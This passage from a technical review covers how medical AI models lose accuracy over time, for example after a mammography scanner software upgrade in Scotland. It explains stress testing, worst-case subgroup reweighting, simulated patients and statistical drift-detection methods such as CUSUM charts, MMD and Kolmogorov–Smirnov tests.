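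The first problem was the manufacturer's preset threshold, at which Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Mia's ranking of the women was excellent, with an AUC of 0.95, but the threshold did not suit the service's five machines, which were all of a model on which the manufacturer had not previously tested Mia. The researchers gave the manufacturer a sample of the local data to set a new threshold.

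They then plotted the recall rate for each machine over time. On four of the five machines it rose suddenly, on a different date for each. The information stored with the images showed that each rise coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia, which had not been updated, would have recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women before the upgrade, depending on the month, and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards.

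The different dates make this unusually good evidence that the software upgrade caused the change, because a shift in the women attending or in referral habits would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time. The first human reader's results hardly changed, with a sensitivity of 85.4% before the upgrade and 87.9% after it, and a specificity of 95.1% before and 95.6% after. So the new software altered the images in a way that affected the program but made little difference to the radiologists.

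The remedy was to use two thresholds, 0.27 for images from the old software and 0.43 for those from the new. A woman with a score of 0.35 would be recalled under the old software but not the new. With these thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women and found 91.4% of the cancers that screening had detected. The first human reader recalled 5.4% and found 86.1%. A screening service could make this correction only if it knew about the upgrade and had enough confirmed cancers from after it. In Scotland there were so few that the researchers had to add 35 more from one machine.

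Newer products can have similar trouble. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services. With cancers counted over 39 months of follow-up, the system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader.

The researchers then connected the system to live images at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, and found a distribution shift large enough that they had to recalibrate the threshold. The shift appeared when the system moved from archived images to live ones, so a larger archive from the same years might not have revealed it.

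Screening services may not know how much their machines differ. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) set out to count the differences across the UK, using images of a standard test object that staff already take for routine quality control. Such an audit can show where an AI program might be given unfamiliar images, but not whether its results would change.

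Sudden changes also affect how often a hospital needs to check. A chief medical informatics officer told Owens and colleagues that one check a year is better than none. An annual check might catch a slow loss of calibration before it did much harm, but if a machine's software changes on a random day, it would find the problem six months late on average.

### The pandemic

COVID-19 was an abrupt change on a much larger scale, and because it began at a known time, researchers could compare a model's performance before and after. *Emerging algorithmic bias* covers three models that predict complications after surgery in US veterans' hospitals. The researchers trained them on data from 2013 and tested them every quarter for the next ten years. They also tested versions updated when performance across the whole patient population drifted. With quarterly results, researchers can tell a decline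 that began in 2020 from one that was already under way.

The pandemic is weaker evidence about causes than the Scottish upgrades. It reached all the hospitals within a short time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. It also simultaneously changed who had surgery, how ill they were and how hospitals treated them. Any of these changes could have made a model fail in 2020, and a model that recovered in 2022 might have done so because only some of them had ended.

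Summary statistics on patients may not reveal a change in the care they can get. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* covers 7.2 million US veterans and 27.8 million yearly observations from 2016 to 2021. The average age was 62.1 in every study year, and the average number of chronic conditions stayed between 2.13 and 2.21. On these measures, veterans in the pandemic year were nearly the same as those four years earlier, though the care they could get was probably very different.

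### Models that held steady

Some models show little or no decline. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* evaluated models for acute kidney injury, sepsis and delirium in several hospitals and found no significant change in AUC over the years. Calibration shifted somewhat for sepsis and delirium. The researchers used decision curve analysis, which weighs correct alarms against false ones at different thresholds, and found that this shift, though detectable, was too small to affect the models' clinical usefulness.

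Inputs can also change a lot without harming performance. In *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) studied a model that warns people with type 1 diabetes of low blood sugar up to an hour ahead. They used about six months of readings from each of 225 adults in an earlier trial, all wearing the same continuous glucose monitor. The model had an AUC of 0.946 on people whose data were not used to train it. The researchers then selected or altered the readings to imitate changes in behaviour and equipment.

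The researchers measured the change in inputs by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. Periods of highly variable blood sugar had a divergence of 0.042 from the training data, but the model did slightly better on them, apparently because sudden drops are easier to predict. When the researchers instead added 20 mg/dL to every reading, as a badly calibrated sensor might, the divergence was only 0.020, but sensitivity fell considerably. A true reading of 75, close to the danger threshold of 70, reached the model as 95. The AUC held because raising every reading by the same amount preserved the ranking, much as happens when a disease becomes less common.

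The size of an input shift was therefore a poor predictor of harm, which matters for any system that monitors only inputs. Random noise of 5%, however, produced both a large divergence (0.144) and a clear loss of performance, because the model treated the noise as rapid falls in blood sugar.

These were simulations, and the monitor is an old one. Leung and colleagues also tested the model on later data from the same trial, up to 150 days after the training period, and found a small, gradual decline in performance. Five months is too short to include a new generation of sensors or a major change in treatment.

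### How common decline is

The most striking estimate comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, who found that performance got worse over time in 91% of 128 cases. Each case paired one of four standard types of model with one of 32 data sets. For each pair they simulated 20,000 launches. They trained the model on a year of data up to a random date t₀, tested it on data from dT days later, and calculated the relative error

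E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the average squared difference between predicted and actual values. A result of 1 means no change, and 2 means that the error has doubled.

This provides little evidence about medical AI, because only four of the 32 data sets came from hospitals, and those concerned how long outpatients waited for an examination. The others covered flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, and the weather in Basel. Vela and colleagues also don't say how large an increase in error counted as degradation, so the 91% may include many small increases.

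The patterns of error are more useful than the percentage. Some errors grew slowly, some stayed low for a year and then rose sharply, and some became more variable while the typical error hardly changed. For one set of waiting times, the error stayed almost flat for years even though the data drifted. On the same weather data, a neural network failed abruptly after a year while a simple regression stayed accurate. Whether a model declined therefore did not depend on the data alone, and two products doing the same job in the same hospital could decline in quite different ways.

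The medical studies don't yield a common rate either. Between the early and mature phases, roughly a year apart, the AUC fell by 0.04 in Kopanitsa's System B and by 0.01 in System C. The trend for gradient boosting in heart surgery was about 0.008 a year, and Davis's kidney injury models lost almost no discrimination in nine years. The Scottish recall rate roughly tripled at an upgrade. An average of these figures would not help a hospital decide when to check its own model.

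Some apparent declines may be ordinary fluctuation. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* (2026) trained language models on radiology reports from 2017 and tested them on reports from 2018 to 2022 in 90-day windows. With the better of two training methods, the smallest model had a mean F1 score (which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.08 between windows. Someone who compared only two windows could easily find a drop of 0.1 and attribute it to drift.

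General-purpose models sometimes change their answers even when the images stay the same. *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* (2026) tested three of them on fracture decisions twice, one month apart. The accuracy of ChatGPT-5.2 fell from 83.0% to 77.8%. Eight of its answers changed from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time. The other two models changed even more answers, also without a significant shift in either direction. A doctor who asked twice about the same patient could therefore get two different answers without any measurable decline in the model's accuracy.

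How common decline appears to be also depends on which models a study includes. Kopanitsa excluded systems that the organisation retrained or adjusted during the study, which makes it easier to see what happens to an untouched model but leaves out hospitals that repair theirs. Vela and colleagues used only models that predicted well at the start, much as hospitals do when they buy the product with the best test results. Because very good results are usually partly luck, a model chosen this way will tend to score somewhat lower the next time, even if nothing has changed.

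Publication bias probably exaggerates the problem further, because a hospital that checks its model every year and finds no decline has less reason to write a paper than a team that finds a tripled recall rate. Hospitals that never check their models create a bias in the other direction, since they will not discover a decline. Nobody knows the net effect. The studies also do not reflect the market, since about three-quarters of FDA authorisations are for radiology, but most of the long follow-up concerns risk models that run on health records.

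A model's performance can decline because the labels have changed, even when the decline is measured correctly. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with sepsis and its model catches 60 of them. Doctors then start to diagnose sepsis in milder cases, which adds 30 patients, of whom the model catches six. Its sensitivity drops from 60% to 51% (66 of 130), though it still catches every patient it caught before. The model needs to change if the new definition is better. But if doctors are merely recording sepsis more freely, the model is no worse than it was, and retraining it on the new labels could make it worse.

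## Experiments that change the data on purpose

Before authorisation, a tester can change the test data on purpose and measure how much worse the model performs, which engineers call stress testing. Follow-up studies find a decline only once hospitals are using the model. FDA's *Identifying and Measuring Artificial Intelligence (AI) Bias for Enhancing Health Equity* describes a need to understand the conditions under which AI devices give robust output. Stress tests could provide this understanding if the changes to the data resemble those that occur in clinical use.

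### Robustness as a worst case

Let ℓ(Y, f(X)) be the loss, a penalty for the answer that model f gives on one case. In the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the expected loss is the error rate. Robustness over a set U of distributions is the expected loss under the worst of them:

R(f, U) = sup over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(Y, f(X))]

Here E_Q is the average over patients from distribution Q, and sup (supremum) is in effect the highest value of this average across U. If accuracy is the measure, this is equivalent to the earlier definition of robustness, because accuracy stays at or above m throughout U exactly when R(f, U) is at most 1 − m.

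The result depends almost entirely on U. For a model with an error rate of 10%, R is 10% if U contains only the distribution of the original test set. If U contains every possible distribution, R is 100%, because one of those distributions consists solely of patients the model gets wrong. The same is true of any model that ever makes a mistake. A manufacturer's claim that a device is robust therefore cannot be checked unless it specifies U. Testers define U by altering the inputs, reweighting the test cases or creating artificial patients.

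### Altering the inputs

The tester starts with a finished model and a labelled test set, then chooses some alterations and a severity for each. On a scan, the tester might add noise, raise the contrast or simulate a scanner fault. In health records, the tester might blank out a laboratory result, since missing inputs accompanied the loss of calibration in Kopanitsa's four systems. The tester applies each alteration to every case, keeps the labels, runs the model again and lists the drops in performance. U is the set of altered test sets.

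*MedMNIST-C* (2024) offered deliberate image alterations for 12 data sets and nine types of imaging. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) applied 40 alterations, 28 of them specific to medical images, to larger models. On questions about images, the medical models lost less than 20% of their performance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that newer versions have since replaced, lost 54%. On outlining structures, nine of the 15 most damaging alterations were specific to medical images, so a test using only generic blurs and brightness changes would have missed them.

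It is hard to choose how severe the alterations should be. A slight blur may change nothing, while a heavy one can erase a small nodule, making it unfair to score the model against the label "nodule present". Developers can also train on the same alterations the tester will use. *MedMNIST-C* recommends this and reports that it makes models more robust, but a model trained on a known list of alterations may handle those well and still fail on images from a new scanner.

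### Reweighting the test cases

Reweighting leaves every case as it is and changes how much each one counts. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right. The worst 20%, a group defined by characteristics such as age and other illnesses, contains 200 patients and 60 of the errors, so accuracy there is 70%. The other 800 patients account for 40 errors, an accuracy of 95%. If the group makes up a share w of the patients at some hospital, overall accuracy is

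0.70 × w + 0.95 × (1 − w)

| Share of patients in the worst group | Weight of each case in the group | Weight of each other case | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (as tested) | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 40% | 2 | 0.75 | 85% |
| 60% | 3 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 100% | 5 | 0 | 70% |

At a hospital where these patients are twice as common, overall accuracy would be 85%, although the model is no worse for anyone. The last row also guarantees that overall accuracy won't fall below 70% as long as accuracy for each type of patient stays the same and no type becomes more than five times as common as in the test set. A maker could write down these two conditions as U, and a reviewer could judge them.

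The tester has to define the group by characteristics of the cases rather than by the model's results. If a model is 90% accurate on 1,000 cases, the 200 cases with the worst results will include all 100 errors, so the model will score 50% on them. Any other model with 90% accuracy would also score 50% on its worst fifth.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, worked out how to find such a group, with funding from the FDA. The reviewer names the characteristics W that may become more or less common, the characteristics Z whose mix must stay the same, and the group's size r as a fraction of the test set. The method then runs as follows:

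1. Split the test cases into several parts, and hold back one part at a time.
2. On the remaining cases, train a model that predicts the loss from W and Z. Call its prediction μ.
3. Find the cut-off η that separates the worst fraction r, by predicted loss, from other patients with the same Z.
4. In the part held back, put each case with μ above η into the worst group, and set h = 1 for those cases and h = 0 for the rest.
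5. Average the following quantity over all cases, where (μ − η)₊ means μ − η if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

η + (μ − η)₊ / r + h × (ℓ − μ) / r

The first two terms give the group's predicted loss, and the last corrects it with the actual losses. In the example above, μ is 0.30 inside the group and 0.05 outside it, η is 0.05 and r is 0.2. The first two terms come to 1.30 for each case in the group and 0.05 for each other case. The average over all cases is 0.30, the group's error rate.

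Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria tested how a sepsis model's accuracy would change if doctors ordered a laboratory test at different rates. They used data from 10,000 patients at one hospital, where doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients, and let test ordering vary while keeping demographics and disease status fixed. In the 39% of cases that were worst for the model, the ordering rate was 23%, the same as at a second hospital with similar patients. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital was about equal to the estimate for those cases and well within its 95% confidence interval.

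This is encouraging, but it is one comparison between two hospitals in the same network. Subbaswamy and colleagues also knew the second hospital's ordering rate when they chose 39%, whereas a reviewer would have to guess it. Accuracy is a poor measure here because 2.1% of patients have sepsis, so a model that never predicted it would be right 97.9% of the time.

*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024), which has several FDA co-authors, adds a step that describes the worst group in words. The researchers built a model, inspired by one in use, that predicts which patients on ordinary wards will deteriorate, and tested it on 60,998 hospital stays. The group could be defined by any of 91 characteristics. The AUC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5%. They set the minimum AUC at 0.944, which a simpler baseline model had achieved,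 and roughly the worst tenth fell below it.

A rule-learning algorithm then described the patients in that tenth and returned 13 subgroups. The lowest AUC, 0.81, was in a subgroup of 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 subgroups combined two characteristics, so a maker who reported results by one characteristic at a time would have missed them. Some of the gap may only reflect how alike these patients are, but that doesn't explain all of it, since the AUC in the worst subgroup rose when the researchers retrained the model with more such patients.

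To test the method, the researchers corrupted the labels of one subgroup in simulated data, then searched for that subgroup. The method found it in 83% of trials, and an exhaustive search found it in 95%. On the hospital data, however, the exhaustive search flagged 748 overlapping subgroups, far more than a reviewer could investigate.

Neither search can find a problem in patients who are missing from the test set. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that if the test set contains nobody with HIV, the method can't discover that the model fails on people with HIV. If only patient characteristics may vary, reweighting also misses concept drift, because it changes only how common each type of patient is. It can be too pessimistic too, because the worst mix of patients it can produce may not exist at any hospital. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) acknowledges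 that a guarantee over arbitrary subgroups may be overly conservative.

### Simulated and generated patients

Artificial patients, which FDA scientists have built from physics simulations, can fill some of those gaps. In *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography*, Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023) start with digital breasts of a chosen density, insert a mass of a chosen size into half of them, and simulate X-rays passing through to a detector modelled on a Siemens machine. Each image's label is correct because the 
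simulation determines whether a mass is present. The data set has about 45,000 images that cover four breast densities, three mass sizes, three mass densities, and five radiation doses. Simulation lets researchers test how dose affects a model without X-raying the same woman five times, which would be unethical.

A model trained on 410 real mammograms did worse on the simulated images than models trained on simulated ones, but it showed much the same trends, finding large, dense masses more easily than small, faint ones. This is reassuring but weak evidence for the simulation, because radiologists already knew that such masses are easier to find. The evidence would be stronger if a simulation predicted an unexpected failure that real images then confirmed.

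Simulated images also look different from real ones. *T-SYNTH* (Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to 9,000 images, including a form of 3D mammography. It attributes much of the difference to manufacturers' secret software for turning raw X-ray data into a finished picture. A mammography software upgrade disrupted Mia in Scotland, so the simulation is least realistic in an area where real devices have gone wrong.

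*Healthcare AI* (Badano, 2024) listed judging the quality of synthetic data among the FDA's open challenges. Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) have since published an FDA tool for scoring that quality in *Beyond Fidelity*. They compared 1,000 simulated contrast-enhanced head scans with 1,800 real ones, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence for brightness was 0.956, close to the maximum of 1. The simulated scans covered only a small part of the variety in the real ones. The best set of synthetic mammograms did much better, at 0.073, though on different image features. Kahaki and colleagues set no pass mark, and they are still studying whether the scores predict how AI models perform.

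Those mammograms came from a generative model, which learns from real images instead of physics. A tester can use such a model to create a whole test set. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) ran the same classifier on 16,761 real image slices and an equal number of generated ones with a matching demographic mix. The AUC differed by less than 1%, but precision (another name for PPV) and two other measures that depend on the threshold differed by 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points. Generated images therefore seem least reliable for checking thresholds, the part that failed first in Scotland.

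A generative model can also edit a real image. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses such edits to predict how the performance of a classifier trained on one scanner will change on another. The researchers trained a generative model on chest X-rays from two makes of scanner, Philips and IDC, and used it to redraw each patient's image as if the other scanner had taken it. They checked the predictions for 18 pneumonia classifiers against real images from the other scanner, matched for age and disease.

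Actual performance fell on Philips images and rose on IDC images, and the generated images correctly predicted the direction of the change for every type of classifier. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for a change in sharpness, the best of five simple alterations.

Half of the 18 classifiers were moved to one scanner and half to the other, so a method could score well just by identifying which scanner was harder. This makes the 0.93 less impressive. Kendall's τ, which compares rankings, was 0.49.

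A method that correctly identified the harder scanner but ordered the nine classifiers for each scanner at random would score about 0.53. The generated images therefore showed which change of scanner would harm performance, but not which classifier would be least affected.

On mammograms, the method predicted the direction of the change in performance correctly in 96% of comparisons but underestimated the size of the drop, especially for one of three scanners. The generator also has to learn from images from the new scanner, so it can't test a device against a scanner or software version that doesn't exist yet.

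Clinicians can check whether an edited image looks plausible, as they did on a five-point scale in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026). This check catches impossible anatomy, but it may miss subtler faults, like those that caused errors by Mia but not by the radiologists in Scotland.

### Training methods meant to be robust

Some developers try to make models robust during training. One approach is to look for patterns that hold in every hospital or period in the training data, hoping they will hold elsewhere. Another, called group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss in the training group where it is highest. This applies the worst-case definition with U limited to groups the developer already has, so it does not guarantee performance on next year's patients.

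Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, ran the main historical test in clinical records. They used intensive care patients from one Boston hospital. An ordinary model for sepsis, trained on 2008–2010, had an AUC up to 0.090 lower on later patients than a model trained on those patients' own period. They then trained ordinary and robust models on 2008–2016 and compared them on 2017–2019. For 100 patients from those last years, 11 of them with sepsis, the results were:

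| Training | Missed sepsis cases (of 11) | False alarms (of 89) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2008–2010 | 5 | 32 |
| Ordinary, 2008–2016 | 3 | 29 |
| Robust (adversarial), 2008–2016 plus unlabelled recent patients | 3 | 28 |

Newer data helped, and the robust method added almost nothing. Guo and colleagues found that across four prediction tasks, some robust models did slightly better than ordinary ones and others slightly worse. However, *DISCERN* (2026) cites a study in which anchor regression, a method that penalises errors linked to the source of the data, helped models transfer across nine intensive care databases.

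A more recent hope is foundation models, which developers train once on very large data sets and then adapt to many tasks. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* studies health records and reaches the conclusion in its title. *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* describes a model trained on sleep recordings from before 2020 and tested on patients from 2020 onwards. On a scale like the AUC's, it scored 0.83 for predicting death (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91) and 0.80 for heart failure. The researchers also tested it on a separate group of patients, but first adapted it using data from 3,291 people in that group, so this second test doesn't show how well the model would work at a new site without such adaptation.

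Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, tested 15 pretrained models on 12 outside data sets. Two models trained on mammograms and text did best on average, but their performance varied between data sets, and training on mammograms did not consistently help. In pathology, *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of 20 foundation models in which none was fully robust to differences between medical centres. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, but correcting for stain colour and other differences between centres did not eliminate the drops in performance.

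A foundation model's score may not carry over to a device built on it. In *MedFM-Robust*, altering the data reduced performance nearly twice as much after LoRA, a popular shortcut that trains only a small set of added parameters, as after full retraining. The score may also be too high if the test images were in the model's training data. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) therefore records which models' disclosed training data overlap with its benchmarks, but this can miss overlap with data that developers haven't disclosed.

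### Do stress tests predict performance in use?

Artificial changes may not resemble real ones. In the X-ray experiments by Stammel and colleagues, simple alterations consistently underestimated the drop in performance on Philips images and did not predict the improvement on IDC images. A maker who relied on these alterations would have overestimated the classifiers' robustness.

Stress tests can be defended as a minimum requirement. A device that fails when an image is slightly noisier will probably fail in some hospital, whatever else the test leaves out. This argument seems right for mild changes that hospitals are known to produce, such as a missing laboratory value or the noise of an older scanner. It is much weaker for severe or invented changes, where a failure may be a poor guide to how the device performs in ordinary use. A device that passes still needs testing at other hospitals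 and monitoring after it is sold.

Evidence from outside medicine gives some support to using artificial alterations as a proxy for real conditions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared models' accuracy on artificially degraded images and on real images taken in poor conditions, and found correlations of 0.69 to 0.86. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) found that average performance over many alterations closely tracked performance in real conditions, but performance under artificial fog or brightness alone did so only weakly. If medicine is similar, testing with many alterations would predict real performance better than testing with one that imitates a particular fault.

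To link stress tests to performance in use, researchers would need to test a range of authorised devices, record the predicted drops in performance before hospitals install the devices, and later compare those predictions with performance measured against confirmed diagnoses. No such study seems to exist. The closest evidence comes from the X-ray and mammography work, which used research classifiers and archived images, and from the sepsis comparison between two hospitals.

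ECRI's project could supply the second half of the study if the makers of the monitored devices agreed to have them stress-tested first. The study would need many devices. With ten, a correlation below about 0.63 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with 30 the threshold would be about 0.36. Some devices would also have to get worse during the 12 months, because otherwise there would be no declines for the stress tests to predict.

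## Tests that watch incoming data without confirmed diagnoses

A hospital may wait weeks or months for the biopsy that shows whether a model was right about a scan, but it can check the scans themselves for changes as soon as they arrive. This is also cheaper, because a computer can compare this month's scans with last year's without a radiologist labelling any of them. However, scans can change without making the model less accurate, and comparing them will miss a drop in accuracy that happens while the scans stay the same.

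*TRIAGE* recommends that hospitals still waiting for labels track the input data, the predicted risks and the model's confidence, and periodically revalidate the model on newly labelled patients. Missing and late inputs are also worth tracking because they tended to precede the loss of calibration in Kopanitsa's four systems.

Watching the inputs can help even a hospital that has labels. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, imagine a hospital that labels 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of its patients are men. If the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, the sample's error rate is 9.2%, the same as the hospital's. If 90% of the patients later are women, the true error rate rises to 18.8%, but the monthly sample still gives 9.2% because it still has 90 men and 10 women. Counting all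 patients by sex would reveal the change.

### Flagging single unusual cases

Out-of-distribution detection looks for individual cases unlike anything in the development data. A single such input, like an unreadable image or an extreme laboratory result, can lead to a confident wrong prediction (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*).

A program first has to turn each scan into a list of numbers, called features, usually with a neural network. It then measures how far a new scan's features x lie from those of the development scans. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance

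D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where μ is the average of the development scans' features and S is their covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. With one feature, D is just the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, it also depends on whether the combination is unusual. Suppose the features are height and weight, with a correlation of 0.8. A patient two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. A patient equally tall but two standard deviations below average in weight has a distance of 6.3.

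Scientists at the FDA's laboratories tested this approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024). They used the Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of features, and flagged any image more than three standard deviations from the development average. With cosine similarity, which generally did better, they flagged 98% of other medical images mixed in with chest X-rays and wrongly flagged 1% of the chest X-rays.

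A more realistic task was to spot children's chest X-rays among adults'. The method flagged 85% of the children's images and 15% of the adults'. On a day with 100 X-rays, four of them from children, it would flag about three of the children's and 14 of the adults', so most flags would be wrong.

The tests' sensitivity depends heavily on the choice of features. For CT slices in the wrong orientation, sensitivity was 98% with features from a network trained on labelled examples of the wrong orientations and 1% with features from a network trained without labels. A hospital would not have labelled examples of a problem nobody expected.

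Zamzmi and colleagues then used the same measurements to detect a gradual change in the daily mix of images. They simulated 60 days with 100 images a day, and from day 31 raised the share of unusual images from at most 1% to a few per cent. A chart that checked each day's average separately often missed the change, because a handful of odd images hardly moves an average of 100. They had more success with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small deviations from day to day:

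Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k)

Here xᵢ is the day's average, μ₀ is its normal value and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half a standard deviation. The alarm sounds when S passes a limit, commonly four standard deviations. With these values, if every day's average is 1.5 standard deviations too high, S grows by one standard deviation a day and reaches the limit on the fourth day. A chart with a daily limit of three standard deviations would raise an alarm only when chance added another 1.5, about one day in 15.

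The CUSUM chart detected the wrongly oriented CT slices two days after they became more common, and the children's X-rays within a day. It also raised false alarms before any children's images were added. The chart doesn't identify the cause of a change, so someone still has to investigate it. Zamzmi and colleagues caution against concluding that the chart responded to the patients' age, because the children's images came from a different data set and may also have differed in hospital and equipment.

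### Comparing two batches of patients

Many harmful changes involve no unusual cases. Suppose 40% of the images in a model's test set are slightly blurred, and the hospital that buys the model has an old camera that blurs every image it takes. Each of the hospital's images resembles many in the test set, so a method that examines images one at a time flags none of them. A two-sample test instead compares a batch of current data with a batch of reference data. Its null hypothesis is that both come from the same distribution, P_ref(X) = P_cur(X).

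For one variable, such as age, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_cur(x)|

In the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, F(x) is the share of patients in a batch with a value of x or less, and D is the largest difference in F(x) between the two batches. If 30% of last year's patients were 60 or younger and 40% of this year's are, D is at least 0.10. With 500 patients in each batch, any D above about 0.086 is significant at the 5% level, so the test would detect a change.

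For many variables at once, researchers often use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel k(x, y), a similarity score that is high for two cases that are alike and near zero for two that are very different:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two reference cases, y and y′ are two current ones, and E is an average over all such pairs. If cases from the same batch have an average similarity of 0.60 and cases from different batches 0.50, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.20. If the batches come from the same distribution, MMD² is zero apart from chance variation. To see how large a value chance could produce, the analyst shuffles the cases between the batches many times and recalculates MMD² each time.

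In a classifier-based test, the analyst trains a new model to tell reference images from current ones, then tests it on images held back from training. If the two batches come from the same distribution, the model should be right about half the time. With 500 held-back images, half from each batch, accuracy above about 54% would be statistically significant evidence that the distributions differ.

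None of these tests requires a diagnosis for the current patients. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, compared them on pathology slides from five hospitals, across which a tumour detector's accuracy ranged from 76% to 93%. They simulated a detector developed on data from all five hospitals and then used at only one. The classifier-based test detected the change very reliably, and the MMD test did well with about 50 images or more. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the detector's outputs were less reliable, but they need no training on data from the new hospital.

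The follow-up, *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024), used 130,486 retinal images from a Californian screening service and a model that grades diabetic eye disease. The researchers filled the current batch with only one group of patients or images, then counted how often each test detected the change. The table gives the detection rates when they trained the tests on 1,000 images from each batch and allowed a 5% false alarm rate.

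| Current batch contains only | Classifier, 100 images | Classifier, 500 images | MMD, 100 images | MMD, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| One ethnic group (average) | 84% | 93% | 35% | 100% |
| Images of lower quality | 81% | 100% | 15% | 42% |
| Women | 8% | 4% | 12% | 18% |

The classifier-based test did best overall, but at this size it detected the change in the proportion of women no more often than it would raise a false alarm. With 30,000 training images, it detected the change 79% of the time. Few hospitals would see a change as large as the simulated one, from 60% women to 100%. A realistic change, say from 60% to 65%, would be much harder to detect.

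Koch and colleagues conclude that effective tools exist for detecting clinically relevant shifts, but their results on the grading model give some reason to doubt that the shifts detected are clinically relevant. The model found 66% of all patients who needed a referral. Among patients with other eye diseases, the easiest group for the tests to detect, it found 82%, with slightly more false alarms, so a shift toward these patients would have raised the model's sensitivity. On lower-quality images and among women, it found 66%, the same as overall. The worst result was 50%, for Native American patients, but only 261 test images came from that group.

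The researchers accept that a shift need not reduce performance. They suggest that manufacturers use the tests in the surveillance systems that EU law already requires. An alarm would start an investigation into the cause of the shift and its likely effect on patients, and the manufacturer would then decide whether to act.

### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

Kore and colleagues tried such tests on a real shift, the arrival of COVID-19, instead of a simulated one. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at three hospital sites in Mississauga, Canada, and a model for detecting 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They drew 500 images from each of two 30-day periods, 30 days apart, and compared the two samples by applying the MMD test to image features combined with the model's outputs. They then moved both periods forward through the archive and repeated the comparison.

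The test detected a shift after COVID-19 arrived, though with a delay. The main measure of the model's performance, its AUC averaged over the 14 findings, stayed about the same. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for data drift. A hospital has more reason to ask whether drift indicates a change in performance, and in this case it did not indicate a substantial change in average AUC.

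The alarm may still have been useful. An average over 14 findings can hide a decline in one of them, and in simulated shifts the results for single findings changed more than the averages did. The labels came from a program that reads radiologists' reports. If the program misread descriptions of COVID-19, the measured AUC could have been wrong while those reports were coming in.

Kore and colleagues also deliberately changed the mix of patients in batches of 4,000 images. The combined test detected a change when they replaced 5% of the current images with images of people aged 18 to 35, but for people over 65 they had to replace 30%. The younger group made up only 6% of the archive and the older group 62%, so the replacement nearly doubled the younger group's share but raised the older group's only to about 73%. That may explain part of the difference, but the researchers found no consistent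 rule about which changes are easy to detect. They warn that a test could protect some groups of patients better than others.

Sample size mattered just as much. To detect an increase in the proportion of men, the test needed batches of 4,000 images with 40% of the images replaced. With 500 images per batch, the result was never close to statistically significant. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000, and by then the test would have lost much of its speed advantage.

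### False alarms when many features are tested

A hospital that monitors 50 features could run 50 Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. If each has a 5% false alarm rate, the features are independent and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

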